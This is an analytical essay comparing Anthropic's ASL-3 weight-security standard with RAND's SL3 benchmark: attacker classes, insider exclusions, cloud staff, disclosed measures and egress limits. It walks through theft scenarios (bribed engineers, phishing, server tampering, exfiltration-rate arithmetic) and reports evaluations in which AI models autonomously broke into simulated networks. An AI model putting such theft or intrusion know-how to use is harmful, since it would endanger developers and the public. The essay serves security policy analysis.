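Suppose a ransomware gang of eight buys a zero-day in remote-access software for $300,000 and spends three months trying to steal Claude's weights. The operation is within OC3's limits, so a system at SL3 should likely thwart it. ASL-3 covers it too, since the gang is a criminal hacker group without state-level resources. Even with the zero-day, the gang would still have to reach the weights and copy them out without anyone stopping the transfer.

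If the gang pays $2 million for a better flaw, it exceeds the OC3 budget, so SL3 no longer covers it, though ASL-3 still does. If a government protects and equips the gang, it might be one of the ten groups that ASL-3 excludes, whichever price it pays. Anthropic's staff would have trouble distinguishing these cases from inside the network.

In a mass phishing campaign, a foreign government agency might send the same fake login page to staff at 5,000 companies, including Anthropic. ASL-3 explicitly covers this kind of attack, and RAND would most likely class it as OC2. By RAND's scores, a criminal gang can trick an employee about as reliably as a major intelligence service, so the class makes little difference for this technique.

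But the classification could change during the attack. Suppose one of Anthropic's engineers enters a password, the agency notices whose it is, and a specialist team takes over. The attack is now a state programme aimed at Anthropic, which is outside the scope of ASL-3, and it becomes OC4 if the agency commits enough people and money. Blocking the email would have prevented the whole attack, so ASL-3 gives some protection against state attacks that only become targeted after they begin.

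ASL-3 and SL3 can differ on a state team that wants only Anthropic's weights. Such an attack is outside ASL-3's scope, however small the team. RAND's levels depend on the attacker's resources, so SL3 should cover a team small enough for OC3, while a larger operation calls for SL4 or SL5. Judging by RAND's zero-day scores, a standard state operation in 2024 differed from a good criminal gang more in how many zero-days it had than in whether it could use one.

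### When novel exploits become cheap

Both definitions date from a time when finding a new flaw and turning it into a working attack required scarce experts, but that has changed quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in.

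The target was somewhat like an AI developer, in that the simulated company carries out sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports this and adds that experts had spent five months building the network, which they expected to hold for some time. In April 2026, the best result had been on a small, weakly defended network, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over completely in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute.

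GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That is a twentieth of the $1,000 that RAND allowed for an amateur attempt. But the test was easier than an attack on a real AI company, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Nobody was defending the network either, whereas a real AI company has a security team that watches for intruders.

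Results are more mixed when models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The best human teams may therefore still have an advantage against the hardest targets, but a gang no longer needs such a team to find a new flaw in an easier one.

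OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI concluded Astra is its first model to meet this threshold. Anthropic had treated a similar skill as rare when it estimated that about ten non-state groups had both that skill and state-level resources.

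RAND marked some attacks as liable to change very quickly, but neither of the two zero-day attacks is among them. The OC3 score of 2 for access to zero-days at scale now looks particularly doubtful.

How many attackers benefit depends on who can use such models. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. These safeguards don't help once anyone can download the weights of comparable models. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking in the AI Security Institute's internal evaluations in 2025, and The Decoder later reported a gap of about four months. The institute cautioned that the narrower gap doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large gains of April 2026. It also sees the gap as time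 for defenders to use the strongest models first.

How quickly AI improves at hacking matters for any definition that a company writes once and does not update. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Length here means the time human experts need for the task. Two years at that rate would multiply it about 34 times, and the institute found that newer models had improved even faster.

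The effect of this on the two attacker definitions is inferred here from their wording and is not a finding by Anthropic or RAND. Anthropic's exclusion depends on a skill (developing novel zero-day chains) and a resource (state-level funding or backing). If AI makes the skill common, only the resource still separates the excluded groups from other criminals. On a strict reading, about ten groups remain out of scope, and ASL-3 becomes much harder to meet because Anthropic must be highly protected against many ordinary gangs that can do what only a few could do in 2023. On a loose reading, everyone with the skill is excluded, and ASL-3 gets easier to meet as attackers improve. The policy's figure of about ten favours the strict reading, but the "APT-level" wording of May 2025 has no number and would allow the loose one.

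RAND's OC3 class can also be read in two ways. If it means whatever ten professionals can do today with $1 million, the same attackers become more dangerous over time, and the measures for SL3 have to become stricter. If it means what ten professionals could do in 2024, a gang with good AI may count as OC4, and SL3 covers fewer real criminals than before. The first reading seems closer to RAND's intention, since RAND said that its scores estimate current feasibility and that some might change substantially over time. RAND can keep its resource-based definition up to date by rescoring the attacks, whereas Anthropic would have to decide whether "about ten" is still a fact about the world or has become a fixed quota.

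However, AI hacking tools don't give a criminal gang a state's legal cover or human agents who can apply for jobs at the target. The gap between OC3 and OC4 is therefore likely to narrow most for attacks over the network and least for attacks that need people on site.

Anthropic's distinction between the state operations that ASL-3 covers and those it excludes is harder to maintain, because it assumed that novel exploit chains were too valuable to use on everyone. If a new chain costs a few hundred dollars, a state can build one for each of a thousand companies, making the campaign both broad and novel. ASL-3 covers broad campaigns but excludes novel chains, so it is unclear whether it covers this kind of attack, which cheap exploits make more likely.

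## Insiders under ASL-3 and under SL3

Whether ASL-3 means the same as SL3 depends mainly on insiders, whom RAND included in its definition of SL3. Under the wording Anthropic adopted in May 2025, the two don't match, because SL3 is largely about employees who work with the model weights, and ASL-3 no longer required Anthropic to stop those employees from stealing them.

RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, which isn't designed to stop them, and made reducing that risk "a key goal" of SL3. Its experts disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger and deserve significant effort. For SL3, RAND advises cutting the number of people with authorised access to the weights and making it hard for those who still have access to copy anything out. The second measure would make little sense if SL3 only had to resist employees without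 access.

SL3 has to protect against an ordinary employee who turns against the company, whatever their job, but RAND left spies planted by a state to SL4.

### What Anthropic changed in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect that March, includes "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 must resist. In a footnote to that phrase, Anthropic promised robust controls against "most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which presumably means capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced.

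The footnote is narrower in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May. There Anthropic promised robust controls only against "basic insider risk" and excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. A basic insider has no persistent or temporary access to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or "can request time-limited access".

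"Sophisticated" therefore refers to an insider's access rather than their skill. A researcher who knows nothing about hacking is a sophisticated insider if they can log in to the right machine, while a skilled hacker on the sales team is a basic one. RAND's typical OC3 insider has significant access but little money or hacking skill, so Anthropic excluded roughly the person RAND described from ASL-3's scope.

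The definitions also overlap, because an engineer who has no access today but could request it tomorrow fits both. This is probably common, because Anthropic had planned since October 2024 to remove standing high-privilege access to the weights and grant temporary access instead. The exclusion presumably takes priority, in which case the size of the excluded group depends on how many people are allowed to request access. Anthropic gave no figure in the policy and didn't explain what counts as a system that processes weights.

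Version 2.2 changed less for state-compromised insiders than it appears to, because version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and gave "insider compromise" as an example of how they might do so. Under version 2.1, an employee working for a foreign intelligence service was out of scope in the main text but in scope in the footnote, unless highly sophisticated. Version 2.2 removed that contradiction and, for the first time, excluded employees with access who act for their own reasons.

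Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3, on 22 May, eight days after the amendment took effect (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic had called the amendment minor, but critics suspected that it had lowered the requirement because its security did not meet the old wording. The policy required a model that needed ASL-3 security to have it immediately or to have interim measures that gave the same assurance.

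The timing suggests that Anthropic may not have comfortably met the old footnote, since it would otherwise have had little reason to narrow the wording that week, but this doesn't prove a breach. Anthropic could have met the old wording with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or staff documenting its compliance could have noticed that the footnote committed the company to more than they thought the risk justified. Press criticism at the time also concerned Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4, which was the subject of Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

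### Anthropic's reasons

In the changelog to version 2.2, Anthropic argued that neither of the capabilities that called for ASL-3 security made it necessary to guard against these insiders. Its argument about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has three premises:

1. The threat involves large numbers of users having access to a model without its safeguards.
2. A universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, is more likely to cause this than theft of the weights.
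3. Relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so they don't significantly affect the level of risk.

The first premise is reasonable. Hardly anyone who uses a model wants to build a weapon, so the danger grows with the number of users, and a thief who keeps the weights private adds few users. But a thief who publishes the weights makes the model available to everyone with suitable hardware. Unlike most governments, an employee who steals the weights out of anger or conviction may well want to publish them.

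The second premise compares how likely the two events are but leaves out how long the damage lasts. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires it to do so promptly, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The premise also becomes less true as Anthropic gets better at preventing jailbreaks, which is the purpose of the Deployment Standard.

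The first two premises apply to theft by anyone, so they alone would equally justify dropping the protection against criminal hackers, which Anthropic kept. Only the third is specific to insiders, and it is about the number of people, not how likely each one is to succeed. A researcher who already has access doesn't need a zero-day or a stolen password, so fifty such people could pose a greater risk than thousands of criminal hackers.

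A better argument would have been that Anthropic chooses these employees. It can vet them and limit their number, and a thief among them would be much easier to identify and prosecute than a gang abroad. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, said something similar that November, pointing out that the company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted.

The other capability was fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic argued that the threats from this capability generally don't depend on stolen weights, because they involve an AI system carrying out sabotage inside the company. Such sabotage doesn't require stolen weights, but critics pointed out that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

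The critics' objection is stronger because ASL-3 security had to suffice until a model reached the next research threshold. Anthropic set that threshold at two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, in a single year, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in methods. A model just below the threshold would be extremely valuable to a rival, yet the standard would still not require protection against the staff best placed to steal it. This is the weakest part of Anthropic's case, although even some critics thought excluding those insiders was defensible for the weapons threshold.

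### Criminals who use an insider's access

Critics also questioned whether Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime without protecting against insiders who have access. Criminals often break into an employee's account or computer and use that person's permissions. ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminal gangs, but a gang that takes over a researcher's laptop starts with much the same access as a researcher whom the standard is not meant to protect against.

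A gang that hijacks a researcher's laptop may not have the researcher's physical security key or know which requests would look odd to colleagues. A dishonest researcher has the key and can give a plausible reason for wanting access. Anthropic could therefore build defences that stop most hijackers but fail against a dishonest researcher.

But defences against criminals and sophisticated insiders overlap a good deal, so if Anthropic takes the criminals seriously, it has to build much of the protection against those insiders anyway. The exclusion therefore matters mostly for what outsiders and staff can hold the company to. Security-minded employees can easily judge the defences by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. After the amendment, an engineer with access who found a way could no longer say that this alone showed a failure to meet ASL-3.

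### Do the cloud companies' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic also runs Claude on computers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff can get physically close to the weights without working for Anthropic. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this put the company in breach of its policy. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the discussion site where the post appeared that November. His argument went as follows:

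1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so the weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of the companies ordered a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
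4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He put the chance at about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and at about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would follow to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He also didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, but he objected that the company had promised something it wasn't doing.

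Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, without exception, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka later reported that Clinton had told him by email that the May amendment dealt with the concern.

Karnofsky, whom RAND had thanked for contributing to its report, said that amendment put the threat out of scope. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. The two replies are compatible if Anthropic applies the same standard everywhere and always excludes the same kinds of people.

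Karnofsky's answer depends on who counts as an insider. He took the word to mean people with authorised access, wherever they work, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. He said he had asked somewhere between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that they read it his way.

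The text of version 2.2 supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached its definitions of insider risk to the words "internal employees", which would be an odd way to describe Amazon's staff. It also required itself to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. RAND's usage is less decisive. One participant in the discussion searched its report and found that it almost always mentions employees when discussing insiders, though the phrase "e.g., company employees" means the term could include others. RAND also lists "vendors with access to information" separately, as a form of supply chain attack.

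The number of excluded people varies widely between these readings. Habryka estimated that a definition counting everyone with access to the relevant systems, including at the cloud companies, would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure, saying he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access and thought insiders at Anthropic outnumbered those outside it.

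The third premise of Anthropic's argument depends on this number. Suppose one in 10,000 people with access tries to steal the weights each year, and half of those who try succeed. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 0.4% with 75 such people and about 12% with 2,500. These rates are invented, but they show that the premise is convincing only if "relatively small" means dozens of people rather than thousands.

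Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders more narrowly, as people authorised to access the weights themselves, and he didn't know why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". He considered cloud employees in scope if they could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, although the decision wasn't his and he didn't know all the details.

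This brought back Habryka's original objection, because most data-centre managers and executives presumably have no authorised access to the weights. If they are in scope, Anthropic must be highly protected against them, and Habryka doubted that it was.

Another participant defended the cloud companies' security, arguing that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to what is on it. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting past such protections.

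Anthropic's account of the technology partly supports Habryka. In a post about confidential inference, which means running a model so that even the machine's owner can't read it, Anthropic explained that encrypted memory protects against some physical attacks. But it said the features needed to share that memory with an accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model, "aren't well established as of yet". Until they are, Anthropic relies on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates customers on a shared machine.

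Anthropic still has some protection from a provider it relies on. The provider has its own guards, logs and internal controls, and Anthropic may have negotiated extra ones. But these defences are least convincing against the executive in Habryka's example, who has authority over the people running them. The public evidence shows that Anthropic's protection depended heavily on the provider's honesty, but not whether Anthropic met its standard against such an executive.

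Habryka suggested that Anthropic make an explicit exception for the big cloud companies, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would push to clarify this in the next version. He also concluded that the policy's level of detail was probably a mistake, because nobody can be sure in advance which protections will matter.

He also said that at this level of capability he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and that security that "screens off most opportunistic attackers" was enough. That is almost the wording of Anthropic's ASL-2 Security Standard and close to RAND's definition of SL2. He was giving his own view, not company policy, but it suggests that at least one senior person at Anthropic didn't think these models needed the insider protection of SL3.

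The scope of ASL-3 still matters under the 2026 policy because, as GovAI noted, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. Anthropic now goes much further in its advice to the whole industry, recommending protection against insiders up to the chief executive.

### Four thefts under both scales

The table applies the two standards to four possible thieves, with separate rows for an engineer bribed by criminals and one bribed by a state. The RAND column is a judgement based on RAND's definitions.

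| Who takes the weights | ASL-3 in version 2.1 | ASL-3 in version 2.2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office employee without access to weight systems | In scope | In scope | Covers it |
| Researcher with access, acting alone | In scope | Out of scope | Covers it |
| Engineer with access, bribed by a criminal gang | In scope | Probably out of scope | Covers it, up to OC3's limits |
| Engineer with access, bribed by a foreign intelligence service | Unclear | Out of scope | Usually not |
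| Data-centre administrator at a cloud company, acting alone | Probably in scope | Disputed | Probably covers it |

An accountant might find a colleague's password in a shared document and use it to look for the model weights. ASL-3 and SL3 both cover this attempt, even if the accountant is an expert hacker. If the accountant persuades a researcher to help, SL3 should protect against both of them, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy puts the researcher outside ASL-3's scope. ASL-3's protection against basic insiders is therefore only reliable if colleagues with more access don't help them.

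A researcher might copy the model's weights during an ordinary working session and publish them, believing that everyone should have the model. A system at SL3 should probably prevent this. Under version 2.2, this theft would not necessarily mean that Anthropic had failed to meet ASL-3.

Karnofsky stressed that Anthropic would still treat it as a serious incident, even though it is out of scope. Some of the company's controls, such as two-person authorisation, might stop the researcher. The exclusion limits what Anthropic promised, but its actual defences may be stronger than its promise.

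Suppose a criminal gang pays an engineer $200,000 for a copy of the weights. A bribe of that size is well within an OC3 group's means, so this is a standard SL3 case. Version 2.2 is unclear here, because it covers the gang but excludes sophisticated insiders such as the engineer. It doesn't say that the exclusion lapses when insiders work for criminals, so the theft is probably out of scope. Both scales cover the theft if the engineer neither has nor can request access to the relevant systems.

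If a foreign intelligence service pays the bribe, version 2.2 excludes the theft from ASL-3's scope, regardless of the engineer's access. Under RAND's classes, a large effort to recruit the engineer calls for SL4, while a small one could still fall within SL3.

An administrator at a cloud company's data centre might tamper with a server that runs Claude to read the weights from its memory. RAND would probably class the administrator as an OC3 insider, since they have significant access and few other resources. On Karnofsky's narrower reading, ASL-3 covers the administrator because they have no authorised access to the weights. If "insider" includes partners' staff and the footnote is taken literally, ASL-3 does not cover the administrator, because they have access to a system that processes weights.

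On Habryka's reading, the administrator isn't an insider. A lone administrator doesn't clearly belong to any of the outside groups on Anthropic's list either, so only the general promise to resist "most attackers" would apply.

If the administrator's employer ordered the theft, however, it would be corporate espionage, which is in scope for ASL-3 unless the employer is one of the roughly ten excluded non-state actors. Habryka thought this exception didn't apply, partly because the theft wouldn't require a novel attack chain. But Anthropic defined the exception by what an actor is capable of rather than the method it uses, and a company like Google has enormous resources and people who can find zero-days. The exception is therefore a more plausible defence than Habryka allowed, although Karnofsky relied on the insider amendment instead.

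A cloud company's operation could also easily exceed OC3's limits. SL3 wouldn't cover such an operation, but ASL-3 would if Habryka is right about the wording. ASL-3 would then be stricter than SL3 against the companies that host Claude, even though it is weaker against Anthropic's own researchers.

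## Measures and proof: ASL-3 compared with the SL3 benchmark

A system that meets ASL-3 would not necessarily meet RAND's SL3 benchmark. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not require the company to implement RAND's list of measures. Anthropic's public descriptions of its security omit several of the most demanding items on that list but include much of the rest. In 2023, Anthropic's list of ASL-3 measures read like a shortened version of RAND's.

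### What RAND asks for at SL3

RAND described the main theme of SL3 as reducing the attack surface, meaning the places where an intruder could get in. A company must already have everything on the SL1 and SL2 lists. It must also keep the weights in a few centrally managed locations, where researchers can't freely make more copies. If it uses a cloud provider, RAND calls for a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud rather than its standard service, and machines not shared with any other organisation. Anyone who needs to copy the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre, must get approval each time from several people, including a senior executive.

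The strictest rule concerns people who have permission to work with the weights. At SL3 even they can't read the weights directly, because someone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggested three ways to let them work anyway:

- They use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that takes in text and returns text.
- They run whatever code they like inside a secure environment that releases very little data, for example less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
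- They work freely on computers with no outside connections, in a room that electronic devices may not enter or leave.

Certifying a function is difficult because even one that returns a single weight per request could give an engineer all the weights if called enough times. RAND acknowledged that many existing ways of working, including popular software for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), satisfy none of the three options. An AI company would probably have to rebuild some of its research tools to reach SL3.

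RAND's example figures for the second option don't fit together well. It suggested a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher and a hard limit of 50 accounts. A single researcher would need more than 80 years to copy out a 1-terabyte model, but all 50 accounts together could copy out 600 gigabytes in a year, which is 60% of the model, not 1%. RAND also advised companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file's full size, partly because a model still works reasonably well if each weight is stored less precisely. On that assumption, someone who had hijacked all 50 accounts would finish in two months.

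The benchmark also allows at most 100 people to have the output-limited kind of access, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts insisted on caps in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The security team needs at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, and one of them must have hands-on experience with state-level hacking. Employees with access to sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. An elite outside team with substantial funding tests the system by attacking it, and the company gives the team the design, the code and employee credentials.

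### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has published three main descriptions of ASL-3 security. In the appendix to version 1.0 of its policy, it committed to a list of "security themes" drawn from RAND's draft. In October 2024, it published a plan of 17 measures, which it called non-binding. In May 2025, when it put ASL-3 into effect, it reported on controls it had implemented.

The table compares these with ten parts of the SL3 benchmark. "Stated" means that Anthropic described substantially the same measure, usually without RAND's numbers. "Not disclosed" means only that the measure is missing from the 2025 report. Anthropic may well have it, since the report covers only some of more than 100 new controls.

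| RAND's SL3 measure | Version 1.0 (2023) | Plan of October 2024 | Report of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights kept in a few centrally managed locations | Stated | Not disclosed | Partly stated |
| Cloud networks and machines reserved for sensitive data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Interfaces that stop even authorised users from reading the weights directly | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
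| Multi-party authorisation | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Regular sweeps for unauthorised devices | Partly stated | Stated | Not disclosed |
| Honeypots (decoys that reveal an intruder) | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Well-funded outside red team with access to code and employee credentials | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Security team of a minimum size, with experience of state-level attackers | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
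| Government standards: NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent, later CMMC 2.0 Level 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly stated |
| Two independent security layers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

ASL-3's measures started out as something like a summary of SL3's. The 2023 list is the closest to RAND's, and the two share more measures than appear in the ten rows. Anthropic promised to limit the number of requests from each set of credentials, to restrict third-party services from accessing the weights directly, to make employees aware that it monitors their work with the weights, and to enforce rules through code where possible instead of relying on people to follow them. All four measures are on RAND's SL3 list.

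Not every shared measure came from RAND, however. In a July 2023 post on frontier model security, Anthropic had already recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that staff ask a coworker for temporary access and give a reason. Anthropic noted that major technology companies already worked this way.

By 2025 this had become Anthropic's two-party control. According to Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and gets a second person's approval. The permission later expires automatically, which fits RAND's rule against permanent access well. But Anthropic didn't explain what approved employees can do with the weights. If they can open the file, they can copy it, and the system falls short of SL3 however careful the approval process. The 2023 commitment to "managed interfaces rather than direct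 downloads" would have addressed the copying problem.

RAND also called it critical that nobody can get around multi-party authorisation. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some controls had exceptions at the time. It didn't specify which controls.

Reserving machines may be the hardest measure for Anthropic to implement, because it offers Claude through three large cloud companies. In 2025 it required these partners to have equivalent controls, including "logical separation", which usually means that software keeps one customer's work apart from another's. RAND, however, asked for separate hardware. Anthropic may have whole machines to itself anyway, since a large model can easily fill one, but this isn't clear from its report.

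The comparison of standards is similarly inconclusive. NIST SP 800-171 is a set of US government requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Anthropic didn't name it in 2025, but listed several commercial certifications, such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and said its programme incorporated standards from NIST 800-53. SP 800-171 draws on that larger catalogue, so a company that implemented enough of the catalogue could satisfy RAND's "or equivalent". Anthropic didn't specify how much of it it had implemented.

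Anthropic's figure for security staff, 5.2% of its employees, includes "security-adjacent" roles. RAND's minimum of 5% refers to the security team itself, so Anthropic may not meet it. A year earlier, Anthropic had put the share at around 8%. Unless it changed how it counted, the rest of the company grew faster than its security staff over that year.

All three documents include honeypots, and the 2024 plan includes RAND's own example, a fake copy of the weights. Honeypots may add little security, since RAND noted that many experts believe they are ineffective.

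### Limits on outgoing data

The 2025 control with the most in common with SL4 limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. In its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described these "egress bandwidth controls" as more specific to protecting model weights than the others, many of which follow common practice at security-conscious companies. Because model weights are large, limiting bandwidth slows their theft. At a gigabit per second, a 1-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy. A slower connection makes the copying take much longer, which gives the company a better chance to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

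RAND has a similar measure at SL4. Hardware, such as a cable with limited capacity, restricts every continuous connection out of the protected system, so that the total data leaving in a year stays below, for example, 5% of the size of the weights. At SL3, such a limit applies only to people who use the second kind of interface described above. Anthropic's controls cover whole environments, as SL4's do, but Anthropic called them "preliminary", published no rate, and didn't claim that hardware enforces them.

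The two limits also work differently. At 5% a year, stealing the whole file would take 20 years, or two years if a tenth of it is enough, even if nobody ever noticed. Anthropic relies on noticing. If *W* is the amount of data a thief needs and *T* is the time the company takes to detect and stop the transfer, the permitted rate *R* has to satisfy:

*R* × *T* < *W*

If a thief needs 100 gigabytes of a 1-terabyte model and the company takes a day to react, *R* can be almost 1.2 megabytes per second. SL4's limit for the same model is about 1.6 kilobytes per second, more than 700 times lower. Anthropic's method therefore allows far more legitimate traffic, but it fails if an intruder stays unnoticed for long enough.

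A limit as low as SL4's would be very awkward for a commercial product. At roughly four characters per token, 1.6 kilobytes per second is about 400 tokens of plain text a second, enough for only four to eight customers if each receives 50 to 100 tokens a second. A company could ease this by compressing the text or dividing its customers among many separate systems. RAND reported a "heated debate" among its experts about rate limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

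Anthropic's rate limits might eventually supply one of the independent layers missing from the table. Anthropic expected that over time the limits would make undetected theft very difficult even for an attacker who had otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems. That would be close to RAND's definition of an independent layer, which has to hold when all the others have failed, but it was still a goal in May 2025.

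Two other ASL-3 controls resemble items on RAND's SL4 list. One is allowlisting, under which work computers run only approved programs. At SL3, RAND asks companies only to track all their software and block what is known to be problematic. The other is SLSA, a framework for checking where software came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. RAND calls for SLSA Level 3 at SL4, but Anthropic used the framework without naming a level. Neither control moves Anthropic up to SL4, because each RAND level also requires everything in the levels below it. Anthropic's use of them suggests that it chose controls to fit its own view of the threats rather than working up RAND's list.

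### From a list of measures to a list of outcomes

The 2023 appendix set out what Anthropic had to build. From version 2.0 onwards, the policy set out what the company had to show. In version 2.2, Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria:

1. It models the threats to its weights and plans how to revise that model.
2. It follows industry-standard security frameworks and extends them where necessary.
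3. It develops plans for audits.
4. It documents how its models will meet the standard on other companies' systems.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard included RAND's particular measures mostly as expectations. For example, Anthropic expected to use "a combination" of monitoring methods that included honeypots, under the name "intruder deception techniques". It also said it would align "where appropriate" with a list of guidance that began with RAND's report. Anthropic could keep that promise while rejecting any single RAND measure it judged inappropriate. When Anthropic described in 2025 how it had followed existing guidance, it named certifications and other frameworks but not RAND's report.

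In 2023 Anthropic promised that, once RAND's report was out, it would publish more comprehensive lists of the ASL-2 and ASL-3 measures it had implemented. RAND published the report in May 2024, but the lists had not appeared by October, when version 2.0 replaced the old appendix, and critics complained. Some also objected that the new standard was vaguer, and that Anthropic was now asking for trust instead of making commitments that outsiders could check, as it had before.

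Others thought the new text was more precise where it mattered most, because it named the attackers and described how Anthropic would test its defences. One of the critics eventually reached a similar view, reasoning that nobody knows in advance which measures will prove most useful, so a company that commits to a fixed list may waste effort on the wrong ones. But this critic added that strong commitments of the new kind require external auditing.

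RAND warned that a company can follow a very flexible framework fully and remain insecure, while a very prescriptive one can distract it from its own needs. RAND chose to be fairly prescriptive because a weak security programme at an AI company could harm people outside it. It also accepted that a company might reach the same goal by slightly different means, so a system that lacks one item isn't necessarily below SL3, though one that lacks many probably is.

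Anthropic's later disclosures supplied part of the missing list. Its October 2024 plan is more detailed than the 2023 appendix, but it describes intended measures. The May 2025 report covers measures in place, as Anthropic had promised, but it appeared a year after RAND's report, and Anthropic noted that its summary table omits some of the controls. Anthropic has decent reasons to withhold details, since attackers could also use a complete list to see what was missing. As a result, nobody outside the company can fill in the "not disclosed" entries in the table above.

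### Who decides that a system is good enough

Anthropic's "highly protected" sounds stronger than "likely thwart", although neither phrase is quantified. Version 2.2 uses "likely thwart" for ASL-2, so the different wording for ASL-3 may be deliberate.

When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that ASL-3 was met, Anthropic required them to share the decision, the supporting report and any feedback with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The policy didn't give either body a vote on the decision. Anthropic would generally ask outside experts for comments too, but mainly to improve its methods later. It expected the two executives to seek views before deciding only if the issue was high-stakes. They also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

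The audit criterion required Anthropic to have plans, not to have passed an audit. Anthropic expected those plans to include independent checks of its threat modelling, an audit of whether a sample of controls worked in practice, and periodic attacks by renowned outside testers. By May 2025, outside auditors had examined its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic called "important suggestions". Anthropic's report contains neither their findings nor an outside verdict on whether the finished system met the standard. Several of Anthropic's certifications had also required audits. Such certifications are useful evidence that a company manages security systematically, but an ISO 27001 auditor doesn't test whether a criminal gang could steal the weights.

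RAND offered no certificate. It cited CMMC 2.0, a US Defense Department scheme with a formal assessment process, but explained that it meant only the security measures. Yet the testing at SL3 is more demanding than anything in Anthropic's criteria. If an outside team logged in with an engineer's credentials and extracted the weights, the system would fail under RAND's approach. The same result might not count against ASL-3 under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, because the policy excludes insiders with that kind of access.

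### Security in 2026

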